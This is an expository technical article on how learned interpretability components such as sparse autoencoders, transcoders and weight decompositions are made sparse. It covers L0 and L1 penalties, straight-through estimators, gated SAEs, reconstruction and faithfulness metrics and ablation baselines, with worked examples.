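# Training methods that make learned interpretability components sparse

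## What the components are and why they are made sparse

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers study the network's weights, which training fixes, and its activations, which change with every input. Even a small language model has tens of millions of weights, so researchers start by dividing the network into parts that they can study one at a time. The architecture already contains some parts, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, but these often turn out to be the wrong ones to study. Much recent work therefore takes a trained network, called the target model, and fits a new set of parts to it, called components. Almost every method for learning components requires that only a few of them be active on any one input, and the methods differ mainly in how they enforce this.

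### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is a single number in a layer's output. Some neurons respond to only one concept, which makes them easier to interpret, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its value alters the model's behaviour on both.

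The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network layer represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere, meaning that one active feature also registers weakly as several others. If features are rare, they are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm.

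In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect by training a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it kept four features, arranged in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

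Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes superposition only in toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Dictionary methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so a successful dictionary is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

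### Three kinds of component

The most common components are directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a one-hidden-layer network that takes an activation vector $h$ with $d$ entries, turns it into a longer list of numbers $z$, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and most of these entries are zero, which is not true of the entries of $h$. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is latent $j$'s direction, and $z_j$ is the amount of that direction in the rebuilt vector. There are more latents than dimensions, commonly 2 to 16 times as many, so that the dictionary can represent superposed features.

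An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how a layer turned its input into its output. A transcoder uses the same two equations, but its encoder reads the layer's input $h^{\text{in}}$ and its decoder predicts the layer's output $h^{\text{out}}$. Researchers mostly use transcoders on the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that applies a nonlinear function at every position of the text. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can help predict the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

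A second approach leaves activations alone and divides up the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each term, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix formed as the outer product of a write vector $u_c$ and a read vector $v_c$. Given an activation vector $a$, the subcomponent takes the dot product of $v_c$ and $a$, then adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. The number of subcomponents, $C$, may exceed the number of rows and columns in the matrix being decomposed, again to allow for superposition.

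The argument for decomposing a network's weights is that the subcomponents add up to the weights the network computes with. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) objects to transcoders because they replace a layer with a function of a different form, and an explanation in that form is hard to trace back to the network's own parameters. Its method also keeps a remainder term, equal to the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents, so that the total is exact. A drawback of rank-one subcomponents is that they split a mechanism spanning several ranks or layers into fragments, which then have to be grouped.

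The third kind is a gate on an existing unit, such as a neuron or an attention head. The gate multiplies the unit's output by a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the unit and 1 leaves it unchanged. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, built a network of this form to save computing time and trained the gates together with the network. For interpretability, the target model's weights stay frozen and only the gates are trained. This takes little compute because there are no new directions to fit, but gating a polysemantic neuron does not separate its meanings.

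### Why reconstruction is not enough

Training components only to reconstruct the target model is not enough, because perfect reconstruction is easy and uninformative. An SAE with $2d$ latents can copy every activation vector exactly by giving each neuron one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values. Gates can all stay open without harming reconstruction. For weights, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the whole target model could count as a single component. Restricting components to rank one still leaves many solutions, because if $W = UV^{\top}$, then $(UM)(M^{-1}V^{\top})$ gives the same $W$ for any invertible matrix $M$, while the read and write vectors change with $M$.

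A small case makes the ambiguity visible. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, represent colours in a plane with three feature directions:

$$w_{\text{red}} = (1, 0), \quad w_{\text{green}} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_{\text{blue}} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A dark red has the code $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$, meaning one third of red and no green or blue, and its vector is $(\tfrac13, 0)$. A salmon colour with the code $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ has the same vector, because the vector's first coordinate is $1 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$ and green and blue cancel in the second. Both codes reconstruct this vector exactly. So does every code of the form $(\tfrac13 + t, t, t)$, because the three directions sum to zero and adding the same amount of each leaves the vector unchanged.

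If at most two colours can be active, every code with all three active is ruled out, leaving only the dark red. For every point in the plane, subtracting the smallest of a code's three numbers from all three gives the only non-negative code with at most two active entries. Sparsity is supposed to reduce infinitely many solutions to one in this way.

It does so by assumption, however. If the colour was salmon, the sparse code is wrong, and the reconstruction error does not reveal the mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe sparsity as a prior belief that most explanatory factors are irrelevant to any given input. That assumption seems plausible for language, where few topics or grammatical constructions are relevant at any one word.

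The example also shows how an encoder can miss an active component. The code $(\tfrac13, 1, 0)$, a strong green with some red, has the vector $(-\tfrac16, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The obvious way to measure the red is to take the dot product with $w_{\text{red}}$, but this gives $-\tfrac16$, which a ReLU sets to zero. The green has cancelled out the red in the dot product, even though the vector still determines the right code. Classical dictionary methods avoid this by searching for the best code for every input. Barez and colleagues note that this is too slow for modern language models. An SAE instead makes a quick estimate with one encoder layer.

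The quick guess succeeds more often when fewer features are active and their directions are farther apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for features that are either on or off, a single ReLU layer with suitable biases can identify exactly which ones are active. If the directions are well spread, this holds for any set of active features up to a size on the order of $\sqrt d$. If the features switch on at random, the layer can succeed with high probability even when the average number active is about $d/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of features. These proofs assume the directions are known, but an SAE also has to learn them. Classical results on dictionary learning also require the directions to be close to perpendicular, which Barez and colleagues think is unlikely in large language models. They advise treating a trained SAE as one valid approximation among several.

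### Few per input and few in total

These methods train components so that only a few are needed on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, starting with 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 stayed alive, meaning they mattered measurably on at least some text. The model needed an average of 205 of the living subcomponents at each position in the text, or about 2%. It needs many subcomponents overall because language requires many different operations, but any single word requires only a few of them.

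Neither the total number of components nor the number active per input is enough to judge a decomposition. One enormous component minimizes the total but explains nothing. A dictionary large enough to store every activation vector in the training data as its own latent would reconstruct that data perfectly with one active latent per input, but it would only be a list of the data. A useful decomposition lies between these extremes, with components that recur across many inputs and combine in small groups.

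Gates can serve either aim. If they are computed separately for each input, they select the parts of the model needed for that input. If one setting is used for a whole task, they select a fixed subset of the model that is sufficient for the task, and the number of open gates is the total number of parts used across all its inputs.

### The shared objective and its missing gradient

Written generally, the methods minimise a sum of two terms, averaged over inputs $x$:

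$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, D\big(\text{target}(x), \text{rebuilt}(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_c s\big(g_c(x)\big) \Big]$$

$D$ is the reconstruction error. For an SAE, it is the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations; methods that work on weights usually compare the model's final outputs. $g_c(x)$ measures how strongly component $c$ is involved on input $x$. It may be a latent's activation, a mask, or a causal importance, which is a predicted number from 0 to 1 that determines how much of a subcomponent can be removed. The function $s$ converts $g_c(x)$ into a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for using one fewer component.

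The obvious penalty is 1 for each active component and 0 for each inactive one, which adds up to the number of active components on the input, known as L0. Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 because it relies on how the loss changes when each number moves slightly, and L0 does not change when an activation drops from 0.50 to 0.49, or even from 0.02 to 0.01. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump between inactive and active, where the slope is undefined. Trying every combination is also impractical, since there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 active components out of 1,000.

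A hard on/off switch anywhere in the network causes the same problem, and the straight-through estimator is one way around it. Bengio and colleagues named the estimator and credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In the forward pass, the switch works normally and outputs 0 or 1. In the backward pass, which computes gradients, the estimator treats the switch as the identity function and passes the gradient through unchanged. Suppose a gate opens when its input $a$ is positive, but $a$ is currently $-0.2$, so the gate is shut. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate's output is $-3$, which suggests that opening the gate would reduce the loss. The true gradient with respect to $a$ is zero, so $a$ would never change. The estimator uses $-3$ instead, and with a step size of 0.1, $a$ rises to $0.1$ and the gate opens.

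The substituted gradient is wrong in general. Bengio and colleagues note that it has the right sign when there is a single layer of switches, but that this is not guaranteed with more layers. They tested it on handwritten digits, in a network with 2,000 gates, each meant to be open 10% of the time. It gave the lowest test error of the seven variants they tried, 1.39% against 1.60% for the next best. This shows that training can succeed on a biased gradient, although a gap of that size in one small experiment does not establish that it is the best estimator.

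The name also covers more than one procedure. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the crude version, which inserts a constant slope, from one derived for neurons that switch on at random. Other implementations replace the switch with a smoothed copy in the backward pass. The amount of smoothing needs tuning, as *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that a sharper copy reduces the bias but makes the gradients noisier.

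Five families of methods work around the missing gradient. Penalty methods replace the count with a quantity that has a slope, most often the sum of the activations (in the colour example $\tfrac13$ for the dark red and $\tfrac73$ for the salmon). Some also learn a threshold for each latent, using a straight-through estimator. Top-k methods keep the $k$ largest activations and set the others to zero, which fixes the count in advance, so the loss doesn't need to include it. Random gates open with a trainable probability, and the expected number of open gates is the sum of those probabilities, which varies smoothly. Stochastic ablation multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its causal importance and 1, trains the masked model to keep the original output, and penalises the importances, which are continuous. Adversarial ablation uses the same setup but searches the permitted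 range for the most damaging masks. This prevents a subcomponent from being treated as dispensable merely because random draws rarely produce the combination in which it matters.

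## How sparsity and faithfulness are measured

Researchers judge a decomposition by how few components it uses and by how well those components stand in for the target model. Both properties have several measures, and the choice matters because a decomposition can score above 99% on one measure of accuracy while another shows clear damage to the model.

### Measures of sparsity

Published figures for L0 are usually averages over a dataset. A component's firing frequency $f_c$ is the share of inputs on which it is active. The frequencies of all components add up to the mean L0:

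$$\text{mean } L_0 = \sum_c f_c$$

The same L0 can come from a few latents that fire constantly or from thousands that fire rarely. This is one reason Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, warn against comparing methods only by their reconstruction at a given L0, because this can miss latents that fire very often and have no clear meaning.

A component is alive if it fires more often than some threshold, but there is no standard threshold. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens (words or word fragments). By that rule, 7% of the latents in the paper's largest SAE were dead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) counts a latent as alive only if it fires on at least about one token in a thousand. A latent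 that fires once in 100,000 tokens would normally be alive by the first rule and dead by the second, so counts from different papers are hard to compare.

Description length combines these quantities into one number of bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active component, the sender has to transmit which of the $D$ components it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and its value, which takes $B$ bits. The total is at most about

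$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The table below compares two invented decompositions of the same four words, with $B = 7$. In A, one latent fires on capitalised words, one on cities and one on weekdays. A fourth never fires. In B, each word has two latents of its own.

| | Decomposition A (4 latents) | Decomposition B (8 latents) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | capitalised 0.9, city 0.7 | b1 0.9, b2 0.7 |
| Rome | capitalised 0.8, city 0.6 | b3 0.8, b4 0.6 |
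| Monday | capitalised 0.9, weekday 0.8 | b5 0.9, b6 0.8 |
| Friday | capitalised 0.7, weekday 0.9 | b7 0.7, b8 0.9 |
| Mean L0 | 2 | 2 |
| Firing frequencies | 100%, 50%, 50%, 0% | 25% each |
| Alive | 3 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Description length | 2 × (7 + 2) = 18 bits | 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 bits |

L0 is the same for A, whose latents recur across words, and B, which only lists the words. Their description lengths differ slightly here, but the gap widens if the code uses firing frequencies. Encoding whether a latent with firing frequency $f$ is on then takes $-f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$ bits. This is zero for a latent that always or never fires and one bit for a latent that fires half the time. With this code, encoding which latents are on takes 2 bits in A and about 6.5 in B.

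Ayonrinde and colleagues examine an SAE on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. Its description length is 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending the 768 raw activation values at the same precision. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because its reconstruction is lossy while the raw values are exact. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text would have the lowest possible L0. The formula gives it a description length of about 2,000 bits, although the paper prints 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. With either figure, its description is longer than the SAE's, so the lowest L0 does not give the shortest description.

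The two measures can also disagree about feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace a broad one. Suppose properties P and Q each occur on 10% of inputs, independently. Two latents, one for each property, have a mean L0 of 0.20. Three latents, for "P only", "Q only" and "both", lower it to 0.19, because inputs with both properties now need one latent instead of two. But describing which latents are on now takes 0.954 bits instead of 0.938. If P and Q nearly always occurred together, a latent for "both" would lower the L0 and shorten the description, so an L0 penalty favors the split in either case.

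Description length is also useful for comparing dictionaries whose L0 counts different things. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose latents switch on in blocks. Its measure includes the bits needed to identify which of the possible sets is active, $\log_2\binom{D}{L_0}$, and a block needs only one label for all its members. Blocks of two to four latents gave the shortest descriptions of the activations, which a count of active latents would have obscured.

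### Measures of reconstruction

The cheapest test compares activations. If $h$ is the original activation vector, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

A perfect reconstruction has an explained variance of 1, and a decomposition that always returns the average activation has 0.

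To test whether the error affects the model's predictions, researchers patch the reconstruction into the model. They run the model up to the chosen layer, replace $h$ with $\hat h$, and run the remaining layers. They usually score the resulting predictions by cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$ in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The increase over the unpatched model's loss measures how much the reconstruction worsens the predictions.

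Cross-entropy looks only at the correct token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution $p$ of the original model with the distribution $q$ of the patched one:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Suppose the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the patched model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.69 nats for both models, so the patch seems harmless. But the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.42 nats, because the patch swapped the probabilities of the other two tokens.

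Many papers turn the patched loss into a percentage called loss recovered. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original loss, $H^{*}$ the patched loss, and $H_0$ the loss when the layer's activations are all set to zero. With an original loss of 3.0, a zeroed loss of 12.0 and a patched loss of 3.3,

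$$\frac{3.3 - 12.0}{3.0 - 12.0} = \frac{-8.7}{-9.0} = 96.7\%$$

An increase of 0.3 nats is large for a language model, despite the near-perfect percentage. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls by 26%. For comparison, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan patched into nine language models raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats. The percentage is high only because zeroing the layer raises the loss so much. With a milder baseline whose loss was 5.0, the same reconstruction would score 85%.

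Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, proposed pretraining compute recovered as a more natural scale. It is the compute needed to train an ordinary language model to the patched loss, divided by the compute used to train the target model. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. Their SAE with 16 million latents, patched into GPT-4, gave a loss equivalent to about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, yet it recovered 98.2% of the loss against the zero baseline. The 10% figure is dated and covers one SAE on one layer of a 2023 model, but the gap between the two numbers still illustrates well how much the choice of baseline can inflate a score. One drawback is that the measure requires a record of how loss falls with compute for similar models, which outside researchers often lack.

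### Why good reconstruction can coexist with worse behaviour

Explained variance and patched loss weight errors differently. For a small error $\delta = \hat h - h$, the loss changes by approximately $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. An error in a direction to which later layers are sensitive changes the loss a lot, while an equally long error in another direction may not change it at all, even though both lower explained variance by the same amount.

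Delisle and Tan traced an extreme case to massive activations, which are unusually large values at a few positions and in a few entries of the activation vector. These values stretch the data so much that, in the middle layers of ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that gets this direction right scores well whatever else it gets wrong. If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance and the error along it is negligible, then

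$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ was 99.888%. The SAEs left 33% of the remaining 0.112% of variance unexplained, so the reported explained variance was 99.96%. Patching one of these SAEs into the model raised the loss by 0.115 nats. An SAE of the same design on Gemma-2-9B had an explained variance of 93.3% but raised the loss by only 0.080 nats. Comparisons between different models are loose, but ranking these two SAEs by explained variance would have put them in the wrong order.

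Delisle and Tan made a cleaner comparison within Qwen-2.5-7B by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back unchanged afterwards. Explained variance rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%, while the added loss dropped by 44%, to 0.065 nats. Not every SAE has this problem, since unexplained variance rose by only 2% to 5% in several public collections when Delisle and Tan recomputed it without the dominant direction. Normalising each activation, or dropping the extreme ones, removes most of the distortion.

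Even without a dominant direction, two reconstructions with equal error can preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with a two-dimensional example. Given activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), one SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both SAEs have a squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1, but only the first causes an error in a later computation that uses just the first coordinate.

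Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra loss term that protects linear readouts, quantities that a linear predictor can recover from the activations. These SAEs distorted the readouts 10.6% to 11.4% less than standard SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and their average output KL on ordinary text was not meaningfully worse. But they did worse on indirect object identification, which tests whether the model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Averages over ordinary text can hide damage to a particular skill, whether they measure output KL or explained variance.

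### Training on the model's outputs

An SAE can be trained directly on the patched output. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version with no reconstruction term, the end-to-end SAE, which minimises the KL divergence between the original and patched outputs. The gradient passes back through the later layers, so the SAE learns to avoid the errors that those layers amplify.

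Output training on its own has a cost, however. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, notes that it tends to make activation reconstruction worse, because many different activations lead to the same prediction. It is also slow, since each step runs the language model both with and without the patch. His alternative is to train on reconstruction error as usual and switch to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

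$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\Big(\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{KL}}$$

The method recomputes $\alpha$ on every batch so that the two terms carry equal weight, and treats it as a constant when taking gradients. This short final stage cut the added cross-entropy loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, except at the sparsest setting, 20 active latents.

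Much of the error seems to have a simple form. Adding a rank-two correction to an SAE trained only on reconstruction captured more than half of the benefit. Although output accuracy improved, some scores on tests of whether the latents are interpretable rose and others fell.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching in a reconstruction tests whether the active components alone are sufficient to reproduce the output. To test whether components are necessary, researchers remove them and check whether the output changes.

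Necessity and sufficiency can differ in simple circuits. Suppose two components are active and the model outputs 1 when at least one of them is. Each component is sufficient for the output, but neither is necessary, because the other still produces it. A researcher who ablates components one at a time would therefore discard both, even though the model no longer outputs 1 when both are removed. If the model instead requires both components to output 1, each is necessary but not sufficient.

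Large ablation effects can also be misleading. Researchers often rank latents by the effect of removing each one, and Delisle and Tan compared such rankings between SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The top-ranked latents were thus harder to find again than random ones, although one would expect the latents that the model depends on most to be the easiest.

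Their explanation is that the SAE builds the dominant direction out of several latents whose components in other directions cancel. For example, it might write the vector (10, 0) as (5, 3) + (5, −3). Removing the first piece leaves (5, −3), which halves the signal and adds a −3 that was not in the original vector. In four models, removing only the part of a top latent outside the dominant direction caused, on average, 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. The model's apparent dependence on a latent was therefore largely a result of how the SAE had split up the dominant direction.

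An editing test by Delisle and Tan supports this reading. They tried to switch a model's verb from "is" to "are" by changing five of the top 50 latents. The success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When they excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, the rate rose to 9%, 32% and 4% respectively, which is still low for two of the three models.

### The choice of ablation baseline

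Removing a component means replacing its value with another. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on another input. Suppose a neuron outputs 5.0 on English text and 5.4 on French, and most of the reference text is English. On a French input, zero ablation removes the full 5.4, including a constant that later layers may rely on, and could do serious damage. Mean ablation removes only about 0.4, so the neuron may look essential under zero ablation and almost irrelevant under mean ablation. Resample ablation also removes about 0.4 if the replacement value comes from an English text, but changes nothing if it comes from a French one.

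Each baseline has a weakness. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model's own components. Zero is at least a common value for an SAE latent, which is off on most inputs. A mean can be a value that the component never takes, such as 5 for a component that is always either 0 or 10. Resampled values do occur, but combined with the rest of the input they may produce a state the model never reaches by itself.

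These choices can change published conclusions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit for the "Mary and John" task by measuring the share of the full model's performance that the circuit retains. Resample ablation of everything outside the circuit gave lower scores than mean ablation. The mean-ablation score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and some combinations of settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%. With a different setting, the original researchers might have found a different circuit.

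Rankings of individual latents are just as sensitive to the ablation method. In GPT-2, about 5% of Delisle and Tan's top 50 latents recurred in another SAE when they ranked by zero ablation, and 4% when they replaced each latent's value at every token with a random draw from its usual values. When they drew only nonzero values, and only replaced the latent where it was already firing, 83% recurred in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. This gentler replacement probably leaves most of the cancellation between latents intact.

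### Why passing these tests is not enough

Mechanistic faithfulness requires the components to reflect how the target model computes its output, and different computations can have identical outputs. Suppose part of a model receives two inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and detects whether they differ. The model computes $a + b - 2ab$, and the decomposition computes $|a - b|$. The two agree on all four possible inputs, so the output KL is zero and loss recovered is 100%. The decomposition's components are also sufficient, and removing either input from it changes the result. But the decomposition lacks the multiplication that the target model uses. Their outputs can differ only when an input is not 0 or 1. For example, at $a = b = 0.5$, the model gives 0.5 and the decomposition gives 0.

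A transcoder has this risk because it learns to imitate a layer from examples of its inputs and outputs. The activations of an SAE trained only on KL are similarly unconstrained. Weight decompositions are more constrained, but many different sets of subcomponents add up to the same weight matrix, as shown in the previous section.

More demanding tests allow fewer such substitutes. Keeping the active components and removing all the others tests only one of a very large number of possible ablations. With stochastic and adversarial ablation, every permitted combination of ablations should be harmless, including the worst one.

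## Penalties on activations and learned thresholds

Until 2024, researchers usually made SAEs sparse by penalising the sum of their latent activations (the L1 penalty). This penalty is easy to train with, but it makes the activations of active latents too small. Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this by determining whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

### How the L1 penalty works

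For an activation vector $h$ with latents $z$ and reconstruction $\hat h$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' activations, scaled by $\lambda$. Unlike L0, it has a gradient usable for training: it adds $\lambda$ to the loss gradient with respect to each active latent's activation, whether that activation is 0.1 or 10.

Suppose there is one latent, its decoder column has length 1, and $h$ is 3 times that column. With $\lambda = 1$ the loss is $(3 - z)^2 + z$. Its derivative, $2z - 5$, is zero at $z = 2.5$, where the loss is $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$. The exact answer, $z = 3$, has a higher loss of 3. For a general target $t$, the best activation is

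$$z = \max\left(0,\; t - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The same formula explains the exact zeros. At $z = 0$, the reconstruction error pushes the activation up with a force of $2t$ and the penalty pushes it down with a force of $\lambda$. If the target is below $\lambda/2$, the penalty is stronger, so the encoder's raw output (the pre-activation) can fall below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to exactly 0. With a penalty on $z^2$, the downward force would fade as $z$ approaches zero, so the best activation would be $t/(1+\lambda)$, which is small for a weak target but never zero.

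An SAE's encoder can reach the same answer without solving this problem separately for each input, by lowering the latent's bias by $\lambda/2$. In the example, this subtracts 0.5 from every pre-activation, which removes a weak signal of 0.4 and reduces a signal of 3 to 2.5.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, called this loss of size feature suppression, and most later papers call it shrinkage. They were trying to explain poor reconstructions such as one in Pythia-70M, a small language model, where patching in an SAE had raised the loss by 0.47 nats. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure shrinkage with the ratio

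$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat h \cdot h]}$$

Dividing the reconstructions by $\gamma$ minimizes the squared error, so $\gamma$ is 1 when there is no systematic shrinkage. In the example, $\gamma$ is $2.5^2/(2.5 \times 3) = 0.83$. In the L1 SAEs they trained, $\gamma$ was below 1 and fell as the penalty weight rose.

### The penalty weight and the decoder norms

The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls L0 only indirectly. One latent at 2 incurs the same penalty as four latents at 0.5, so the sum of the activations is a poor measure of how many latents are active. In the one-latent formula, a latent stays active if its target exceeds $\lambda/2$, and the number of such targets depends on the data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) rescaled activations so that a given $\lambda$ would have the same effect in different models, but the resulting L0 still varied widely.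 The table gives the mean L0 of SAEs with 131,072 latents. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output.

| Where the SAE was trained | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

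L0 can also change substantially when the loss barely changes. In some cases, halving the number of latents and doubling the training time changed the squared error and the L1 by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Researchers who want a particular L0 therefore have to train several SAEs with different penalty weights.

An SAE can also lower the L1 penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder columns to compensate. In the example, it could shrink the activation from 3 to 0.3 and lengthen the decoder column from 1 to 10. The reconstruction would still be exact and the latent would still be active, but the penalty would fall from 3 to 0.3. Repeating this would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

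One remedy is to hold every decoder column at length 1 throughout training. Another, which Anthropic adopted in 2024, is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder column $w_j$:

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j \,\|w_j\|$$

Rescaling leaves this product unchanged, so the columns can have any length. Anthropic believed this was the most important change in its new training recipe, which left fewer than 1% of latents dead.

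### Gated SAEs

Shrinkage arises because one number determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Only the first decision needs a penalty, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each latent two pre-activations:

$$z_j = \mathbf{1}\big[\pi^{\text{gate}}_j > 0\big] \cdot \text{ReLU}\big(\pi^{\text{mag}}_j\big)$$

The first factor is a gate, equal to 1 if $\pi^{\text{gate}}_j$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The second is the magnitude. Both pre-activations project $h$ onto the same direction but can scale and shift the result differently, so the design needs only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary SAE.

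Because the gate is a hard switch, training it takes a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h(z)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \text{ReLU}\big(\pi^{\text{gate}}_j\big) + \big\|h - \hat h_{\text{frozen}}\big(\text{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}})\big)\big\|^2$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. No gradient passes back through the switch, so this term gives no signal about when a gate should open. The second term is an L1 penalty on only the gate's pre-activations. On its own it would push every gate shut, so the third term penalizes errors in reconstructing $h$ from those pre-activations. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken pre-activations don't distort the real decoder.

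In the running example, the second and third terms give the gate the loss $(3 - \pi)^2 + \pi$, so its pre-activation settles at 2.5, which is positive, and the gate opens. The magnitude has no penalty, so it settles at 3. The penalty still shrinks the gate's pre-activation, but that number only determines whether the gate opens. For a weak target of 0.4, the pre-activation falls to zero or below, and the latent stays off.

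Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated and L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A gated training step takes up to 50% more compute, so they gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents. At many sites in the models, the gated SAEs recovered the same share of the loss with about half the L0, and their $\gamma$ was close to 1. Part of the advantage in L0 may be superficial, because L1 SAEs tend to have many tiny activations that raise L0 but hardly affect the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning after training, which takes little compute, might close some of the gap.

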